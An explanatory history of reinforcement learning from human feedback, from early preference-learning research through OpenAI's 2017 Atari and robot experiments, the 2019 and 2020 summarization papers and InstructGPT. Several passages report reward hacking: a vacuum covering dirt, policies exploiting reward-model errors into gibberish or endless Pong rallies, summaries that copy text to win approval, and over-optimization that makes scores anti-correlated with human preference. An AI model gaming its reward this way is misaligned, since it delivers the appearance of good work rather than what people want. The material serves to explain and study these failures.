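# OpenAI's adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and why academics followed

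## How machines learn from human comparisons, and who studied it before 2017

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of which of its outputs is better. Few researchers studied it in 2017, when OpenAI published its first paper on the subject. By 2024 it had become a main subject of machine learning research, in universities as well as companies.

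OpenAI's results may have convinced academics that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked. Academics may also have joined in once they could download the data, software and models that the work requires, or because the commercial success of chat assistants, especially ChatGPT, drew them in. These explanations are compatible. Weighing them depends partly on what a researcher needs to work on RLHF, so this section explains the method first.

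### Policies, rewards and goals that nobody can write down

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A system, usually called an agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In a video game, the reward can be the score. When the agent is a language model, the policy is the model itself. The situation is the text so far, and the actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, often around 50,000 of them.

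All of this presupposes that somebody can write the reward down, and often nobody can. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which OpenAI wrote with the AI laboratory DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which one. A plausible guess can go badly wrong. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) describe a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, so it can also earn the reward by covering the dirt up. They also mention simulated cancer treatment, where a patient's death ought to carry an infinitely negative reward. Standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer has to assign an arbitrary finite value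 to the patient's life.

One solution is demonstration, in which an expert performs the task and the system either copies the expert or infers a reward from the expert's behavior (inverse reinforcement learning). But this requires an expert who can do the task, and people struggle to control, for example, a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. They can usually still tell which of two attempts looks better, and RLHF relies on that ability.

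### Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model

RLHF has three steps: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the policy against the reward model. For a language model, the first step requires a model that already produces passable text. It generates two or more responses to each of many prompts, and people mark which they prefer.

Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a guide from a company that hosts open models and datasets, explains that scoring responses, for example out of ten, gives noisy and uncalibrated results because people differ in their standards. The same response might get a seven from one rater and a five from another. Comparisons avoid this problem, though raters can still disagree about which response is better.

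The second step exists because human attention is expensive. A reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can afford to have a person judge all of it. So researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the judgments. It takes an output and gives it a single score, r. The usual link between scores and judgments is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

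P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If A and B have the same score, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives about 88%, and a gap of three about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

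Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. The program makes a larger correction to the network in the second case.

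The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The formula also assumes a single scale of quality on which every output has a place. If half of the raters like short answers and half like long ones, the reward model will learn that length makes no difference, even though every rater cares about it. Wirth and colleagues describe the assumption that any two options can be ranked as one of the field's limitations.

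The formula also implies that raters almost never make mistakes when the gap is wide, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

### Training the policy, and the KL penalty

In the third step, the reward model serves the same purpose as the score in a video game. The language model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update to the language model small. No person takes part in this loop, so a fairly small number of human judgments can be enough to train on many responses. Hugging Face put the usual number at roughly 50,000 labelled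 comparisons at the end of 2022.

The reward model only approximates people's judgments, and it is sometimes wrong. It learned from comparisons between fairly ordinary responses, so it has to extrapolate when it scores strange text. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards high scores, including mistaken ones. If nothing restrains it, the language model can drift into gibberish that the reward model rates highly, much as the vacuum cleaner exploited its badly written reward.

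The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from:

total reward = r − β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, the training program keeps an unchanged copy of the initial model, computes each new response's probability under the trained model and under the copy, and takes the logarithm of the ratio.

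Suppose β is 0.1 and the trained model has become ten times as likely as the initial one to give a certain response. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the response loses 0.23 points, which a modest improvement in quality would offset. A string of gibberish that has become 10^20 times as likely loses 4.6 points. To offset that loss, the gibberish would need a lead of 4.6 points over another response, and by the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose a response with that lead 99 times in 100.

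The penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If β is too low, the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and if β is too high, the policy barely changes. Another safeguard is to keep collecting comparisons on the policy's latest outputs, so that people can see the ones that exploit these errors and rate them lower. Christiano and colleagues ran all three steps at the same time partly for this reason.

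### The research before 2017

OpenAI did not invent any of this, and never claimed to. Christiano and colleagues write that others had considered the basic approach before, refer to "a long line of work", and name the papers they followed most closely.

Some early systems used approval rather than comparisons. Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO, took its users' responses as a reward, and Thomaz and Breazeal had a human trainer reward an agent in a virtual kitchen. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, built an agent that learned a model of the trainer's approval and acted on the model's predictions, so it could carry on when the trainer stopped. They first tried this on the game Tetris in *TAMER* (2008) and gave a fuller account in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). Trainers watched the agent play and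 pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines a game by their third game. The best program without a trainer reached 586,103 lines, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing useful in the first 500. Nineteen people trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the four without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

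TAMER is more a related method than a direct predecessor of RLHF. At each step, the agent chose the action that its model predicted the trainer would approve of most, and it relied on the trainer to consider long-term consequences. The model of approval was a weighted sum of features that the researchers defined.

A separate field, preference-based reinforcement learning, studied how machines could learn from comparisons. Riad Akrour and two colleagues in France came to it from work on robot swarms, where engineers know what the swarm should do as a whole but not what reward to give each robot. In their method, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the agent demonstrates a behaviour and an expert judges whether it beats the best one so far. The agent then updates its estimate of what the expert wants and chooses the next behaviour to show. After about 15 judgments, the method matched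 another that had started from an expert's demonstration.

No expert took part, however. In the cancer-treatment test, a few lines of code picked whichever treatment left the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve simulated months. Deriving preferences from numerical results was normal practice. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) did the same in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which set out a formal framework for the field. In the same year Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, proposed comparing short clips, which are easier for a person to judge than whole runs and which OpenAI later used too. But Wilson's team also used a program as the judge, and it compared each clip with the behaviour of a policy they had designed by hand. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based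 Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to know or estimate in advance how the environment responds to actions.

Akrour and colleagues say they used simulated judges because these are free and make experiments easy to repeat. But simulated judges cannot show whether the method works with people who are tired, inconsistent or in disagreement. According to Wirth and colleagues, nearly all the work outside a few robot and board-game projects used toy problems, with preferences computed from known scores. One exception was a robot arm that learned to hand a bottle to a person. Another was a chess program that learned from experts' annotations of recorded games, and its best results took 2.12 million preferences and a set of 15 ready-made features. The field was also small, and seven of the sixteen entries in the overview of test problems in Wirth and colleagues' survey have Akrour, Fürnkranz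 or Wirth as an author.

Language researchers worked on the same problem, mostly with ratings. The system closest to RLHF was a telephone service for finding restaurants in Cambridge, England. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained the service's policy and reward model together on calls from real users. After a call, the system asked the user whether the call had succeeded, but only if the reward model was unsure. But the policy chose among only 20 types of action, and templates supplied the words. Su and colleagues knew that people are better at relative judgments than at absolute scores, but they decided against comparisons because having users rank pairs of dialogues seemed too costly to scale.

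At Facebook, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, trained a question-answering bot on a teacher's reactions to its answers, first with a scripted teacher and then with paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Translation was harder, because a twenty-word sentence has about 10^94 possible translations when the vocabulary has 50,000 words, and the system gets a rating for only one of them. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber worked on this problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (July 2017), whose abstract already uses the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback". They simulated the human ratings by taking scores from BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, then rounding them, skewing them and adding random variation. The real ratings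 they studied varied so much that a translation with an average score of 50 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from a single rater.

These systems relied on simulated feedback and small tasks partly because of how they represented what people want. Christiano and colleagues describe the reward in Akrour's work as a weighted sum of hand-coded features, on tasks with at most four degrees of freedom. That is a little unfair to APRIL, which did use a weighted sum but got its features by automatically clustering the agent's sensor readings. Wirth and colleagues concluded that existing methods needed either many preferences or a well-chosen set of features, and that choosing the features took expert knowledge and was not always possible. Nobody had a short list of features for a good summary or a helpful answer. Deep neural networks can learn their own features from raw input, and Christiano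 and colleagues claimed that their main contribution was making human feedback work at the scale of these networks.

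## OpenAI's work from 2017 to 2020: from simulated robots to summaries

### Why OpenAI took it up

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, after a PhD in learning theory. He worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want, and had been writing about human feedback since 2015. In his retrospective essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people rate an AI system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system to act in ways they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people may be unable to judge the consequences of an action, and because a system might behave well throughout training and later do something harmful too quickly for anyone to stop it.

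Few people were interested in these difficulties. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical for much more mundane reasons. The remedies he had in mind also depended on expensive feedback. One was iterated amplification, in which AI systems help people make the judgments that train the next system. Nobody could build that until the basic method worked, so he set out to get it working and then study how it failed. In 2021 he told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that he thought of RLHF as "the most basic thing you can do".

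Christiano wrote his essay in reply to critics who thought RLHF had done more harm than good, partly by making AI more profitable, so he had a reason to stress the safety motive. But OpenAI gave the same motive at the time. *Learning from human preferences*, its announcement of the 2017 work, begins with the need for safe AI and warns that a slightly wrong goal can lead to "undesirable and even dangerous behavior".

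At first Christiano considered using a program as the judge, as many earlier researchers had. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

### The 2017 experiment

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each already had a reward or a score, but the researchers hid it from the agent, even blacking out the part of the screen where the Atari games show the score. The agent could learn what to do only from human comparisons. Afterwards, the researchers used the hidden reward to measure how well the agent had done and to compare it with agents that had learned from the reward directly.

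The judges were mostly contractors, who got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and played each Atari game for five minutes before they started. They watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip in which better things happened. They could also call a tie or say they couldn't tell. A comparison took three to five seconds, so each experiment needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time.

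The reward model predicted a reward for each moment of a clip. The sum of these rewards was the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula, which allowed for a 10% chance that a person answered at random. The model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, and the agent received the average of their predictions as its reward. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent people the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most, but on some tasks random pairs worked better.

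On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also replaced the human judges with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as effective as the program's to equally effective. With 1,400 of the program's comparisons, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success. The results with human judges are less reliable than those with the program, because each comes from a single training run and an author judged the clips on two of the eight tasks.

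The Atari games were harder, and the results with 5,500 human comparisons varied:

- On most games, human feedback did about as well as the same number of comparisons from the program, or slightly worse. It often did only as well as 40% fewer of them.
- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 of the program's comparisons were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the program's comparisons never got there, though the agents improved a lot.
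- On Qbert, the agent trained by people never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.
- On the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat the ordinary algorithm the researchers used. An agent that is still acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

The researchers then turned to behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. They also taught another robot to move forward on one leg, and a car in the video game Enduro to keep level with the traffic. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) pointed out that tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails would need more feedback,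 which could get expensive.

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent trained this way on Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had been trained only on clips of beginner play, so it captured only part of the game's objective. The researchers concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

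### The first language models

Christiano thought language was the most important place to study RLHF, and he tried it there almost immediately. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague who worked on language models, helped him build a prototype with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which language researchers commonly used before the transformer. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype around the end of that year. He says both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

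Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in the same period. He wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. He was even more convinced than Christiano that this work should be done on language models. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was still developing its language model GPT-2.

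The team published its first results in 2019 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues), which used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Unlike the robots, the model was already competent when the reinforcement learning began, since it could write fluent English. The team trained it with PPO and added a KL penalty, an idea they took from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it for music and dialogue. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

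The data-labelling company Scale AI supplied the judges. They picked the best of four responses instead of the better of two, which made better use of the time they spent reading each prompt.

In two of the tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a style that was either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for positivity and 86% for descriptiveness. The team also trained a model for positivity without human judgments, using a classifier that could tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. People preferred the model trained on human judgments 77% of the time. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 made little difference, and so did collecting them during training.

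The other two tasks were summarizing posts from the discussion site Reddit and summarizing news articles. For each, the main model learned from 60,000 comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues then asked people to compare its summaries with several alternatives:

| Alternative | RLHF preferred, Reddit posts | RLHF preferred, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
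| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

A model of this size should not beat human writers 96% of the time, and the last row of the table suggests it did so because it had learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It showed some skill in choosing them. On Reddit, 28% of its summaries began with the first three words of the post, but almost none did when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay".

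Copying is an easy way to produce an accurate summary. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For the supervised model, only 8 Reddit summaries and 19 news summaries were accurate, because it paraphrased badly and often mixed up names. The researchers had told the labellers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying.

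This doesn't explain why the labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text, which is a fast way to decide that a summary is accurate. When two of the authors each picked from the same sets of four Reddit summaries, they agreed 61% of the time. An author and a labeller agreed less than half the time, and random guessing would produce 25% agreement. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that the models had matched the labellers' preferences, "though those preferences did not always match our own".

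The team had learned from the 2017 Pong experiment to collect judgments throughout training, which made the problem harder to notice. Scale had to return the judgments quickly, and by the time it identified a poor labeller, that person's answers might already have gone into the reward model. The system was also fragile. In one run, a coding error reversed the reward, so the model learned to write what people liked least, while the KL penalty still kept its English natural. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and didn't find out until the run had finished.

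It was also unclear how much the continuous feedback had helped. On Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained this way over one trained on comparisons collected in advance 64% of the time in the main results, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 71%. The comparisons between models were noisy. On Reddit posts, for example, a model trained on 30,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 60,000, but it lost to that model on news. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect judgments in large batches from then on, with a round of training between batches.

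### Better labels and larger models

Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the team's next paper, used largely the same method, but the team changed how it worked with labellers.

OpenAI hired its labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour so that they had less reason to rush. During paid training, new labellers could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the worst performers. Before labellers saw the original post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then compared two summaries, using a nine-point scale to show how confident they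 were that one was better.

On a test set, labellers now agreed with the researchers about as often (77% of the time) as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because guessing at random between two summaries gives 50% agreement.

The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and trained models in the style of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They first used supervised learning to fine-tune each model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. People preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to the users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger RLHF model did better still. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries seven out of seven, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the users'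 summaries.

People preferred the RLHF models' summaries partly because they were longer and so could cover more. After Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the users' own about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over its supervised counterpart.

Copying no longer explained the result. In the larger RLHF model's summaries, 46% of word pairs also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the supervised model. In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the user's own summary 97% of the time, but the 2020 labellers rated such extracts poorly. The two projects filtered the Reddit posts differently, so better labelling may not fully explain the change.

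On news articles, though, careful labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries. When the researchers looked at 20 cases in which this preference was strong, they found that 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The human-written summaries were "highlights" from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. So some of the strange preferences from 2019 were probably reasonable. The larger RLHF model, which had never trained on news summaries, scored 5.25 out of 7 on these articles. A model of the same size that had trained on them scored 5.4, and its summaries were about 70% longer.

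Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison with supervised learning. Their supervised models imitated summaries by ordinary Reddit users, while the RLHF models also benefited from thousands of hours of careful paid work. A fair test would have paid labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries for the supervised models to imitate, but the team found this too expensive. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF can beat imitation of the summaries already available, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of a labeller's time than writing them.

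### Pushing too hard against the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also measured what happens when training exploits the reward model's mistakes. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Then they asked people to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from the initial model, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more and more, but people liked them less. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

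The final models stayed at a KL divergence of 14 to 18, while the most extreme policy in the test reached 250. At a divergence of 14, a typical summary is about a million times as likely as it was under the initial model, but if the summary is 40 tokens long, each token is only about 1.4 times as likely on average. At 250, each token is about 500 times as likely, and little of what the initial model learned about language can survive such a large change.

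Optimizing too hard for ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, also made summaries worse. The researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. The learned reward was therefore a better target than ROUGE, even though optimizing too hard for it had the same effect.

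Some of the reward model's flaws were easy to find. When people edited a summary to make it shorter and better, other people preferred the edited version about three times in four, but the larger reward model did so only about two times in three. It also somewhat favored summaries consisting of the post's title written twice. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

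### What the projects cost

None of the three papers gives a full budget, but they report enough to show how the work grew:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Policy | Small networks trained from scratch | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | GPT-3 style, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Human comparisons | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Up to 20,000 per style task and 60,000 per summary task | 64,832 |
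| Reported computing | One GPU for about a day per Atari game | No total given | About 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on the larger model |

In 2017, an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, which almost any university laboratory could have paid. The 2019 project is harder to price. Its label counts leave out some of the human work, because Scale also gave labellers test questions and threw away the answers of those who did badly.

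By 2020 the work had become far more expensive. Stiennon and colleagues report "thousands of labeler hours" for the training data. Even 2,000 hours would cost about $14,000 at the minimum wage. That would be nearly two minutes per comparison, whereas the judges of robot clips had needed a few seconds. The final stage of training alone took 320 GPU-days for one model, or 40 days on a machine with eight GPUs. The team also built its own labelling website and started from large pretrained models that OpenAI had already paid for. OpenAI released code and human judgments from both language projects, but outsiders who wanted to repeat the work at full scale would have had to supply everything else themselves.

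Christiano says that by the end of this project the method seemed ready for production. Some members of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which became a separate team. Others began working on the problem that had interested Christiano from the beginning, starting with simple tasks in which people needed help from AI systems. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 experiment at DeepMind, took over the team.

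## InstructGPT and ChatGPT: the method becomes a product

### What customers wanted from GPT-3

Lowe's team set out to improve GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI sold access to it through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model and get text back. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, but customers wanted it to do what they asked. These are different tasks because the text that follows a request on a web page is often not an answer.

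In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike said that if someone asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though it were completing a random web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's solution, gives more examples. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and didn't pick one.

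Customers could get around this by writing the beginning of a text that would naturally continue with the answer they wanted. To get a simple summary, for example, they could write that their second grader had asked what a passage meant, paste in the passage, and end with "I rephrased it for him, in plain terms". They could also put a few worked examples before the real question, which researchers call few-shot prompting. These tricks took skill and didn't always work.

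They also left OpenAI short of training data, since customers who had adapted to GPT-3 rarely wrote plain instructions. OpenAI had its labellers write the first instructions, some of them based on what people had said they would use the API for. It trained a model to imitate the labellers' responses and released it to customers as a beta version in January 2021. Customers could now type what they wanted, and OpenAI collected their prompts to train the next models. It used only prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where customers saw a notice that their prompts might be used for training.

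The prompts covered a much wider range of tasks than OpenAI's earlier experiments had. About 46% asked the model to generate text such as a story, an email or an advertisement. Another 12% were general questions, and 11% asked for ideas. Summarization, the subject of the 2020 project, made up 4%.

### The labellers and the three datasets

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote responses and ranked the models' outputs. OpenAI chose them with a screening test. It looked at whether they agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive and which outputs were better, and at how well they answered delicate prompts. As in 2020, the researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

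The training had three stages, each with its own prompts:

| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The 33,207 rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties, compared with about 65,000 in the 2020 project. But pairs from the same ranking overlap, so they carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons.

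### The reward model and the training objective

In the first stage, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the labellers' responses. In the second, they trained a reward model on the rankings. For a prompt x with K ranked responses, the loss is:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over all pairs of log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the response the labeller ranked higher in a pair, y_l is the one ranked lower, and r is the reward model's score for a response to the prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry loss from the earlier projects, averaged over all the pairs in a ranking, so a prompt with nine responses counts no more than one with four.

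The team first shuffled all the pairs together as separate training examples. Each response then appeared in as many as eight pairs, and after a single pass the reward model overfitted, doing well on the training data but worse on new data. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved the problem. It also took much less computation, because the network scored each response only once.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the model it scored had 175 billion. The team had tried a reward model with 175 billion, but its training could be unstable, and using it would have required far more compute in the third stage.

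In the third stage, the language model responded to customers' prompts and PPO adjusted it to increase this quantity:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β × log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ × average of log π_RL(z)

The first average is over prompts x and the responses y that the model writes to them. The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score.

The second term is the KL penalty. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gave to it. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, a light penalty. A response that has become ten times as likely loses only about 0.05 points. It would have to become about 5 × 10^21 times as likely to lose a whole point, but in a response of 100 tokens, that means each token becoming only about 1.65 times as likely on average.

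The last term, which was new, rewards the model for still predicting z, a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The number γ sets the term's weight. The team added it because training on customers' prompts alone had made the model worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this drop in performance an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid a method that caused one. A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore the scores on the two reading tests where they tried it, and it reduced the reward a lot. Mixing in the original text made the drop smaller on every test, although the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

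Unless otherwise stated, "InstructGPT" means the models trained with all three terms. There were three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

### Results

The result that OpenAI put in the paper's abstract was that labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The large InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, also beat every alternative of its own size:

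| 175-billion-parameter alternative | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on labellers' responses | 73% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on T0 | 79% |

The prompt in the second row won a small competition in which two of the authors each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of customers' instructions.

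FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classifying a review or answering a question about a passage, rewritten as instructions. Researchers already knew that training on such collections helped models with tasks they had not seen. The team trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, but the models did no better than GPT-3 with a good prompt, probably because public datasets favor tasks that a program can grade. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison favored InstructGPT, since the test prompts came from the same kind of source as its training data. But it also suggests that researchers without access to real users were working on an unrepresentative set of tasks.

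The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is the most informative about RLHF itself. Imitating the labellers' responses already made GPT-3 much better, so the 85% figure doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone. The 73% figure comes closer, but the RLHF model also benefited from 33,000 rankings that the supervised model never used. As in 2020, the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if labellers had spent that time writing more responses.

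To check two other ways the test might have been unfair, the team repeated it with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with labellers who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. Labellers preferred InstructGPT by similar margins.

The results on safety were more mixed:

- **Invented facts.** On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.
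- **Truthfulness.** TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvement "small but significant". They also thank two of the test's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring had overstated the gains.
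- **Toxicity.** With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without the instruction, there was no difference. When asked to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.
- **Bias.** The researchers used pairs of sentences designed to reveal stereotypes, to which an unbiased model would give equal probability. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and with an instruction to be respectful it was more biased by this measure.

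InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although its training data was at least 96% English and contained very little code. It sometimes replied in English to instructions written in another language.

InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false premise and offered several theories. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to be sure. The team suspected that they had caused this hedging by telling labellers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty.

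### The cost

Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10^15 calculations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so RLHF added about 1.6% to the computation. Supervised fine-tuning alone took 4.9, or about 0.1%. Ouyang and colleagues say that their data collection and experimental runs also cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost, but they don't give a figure for either.

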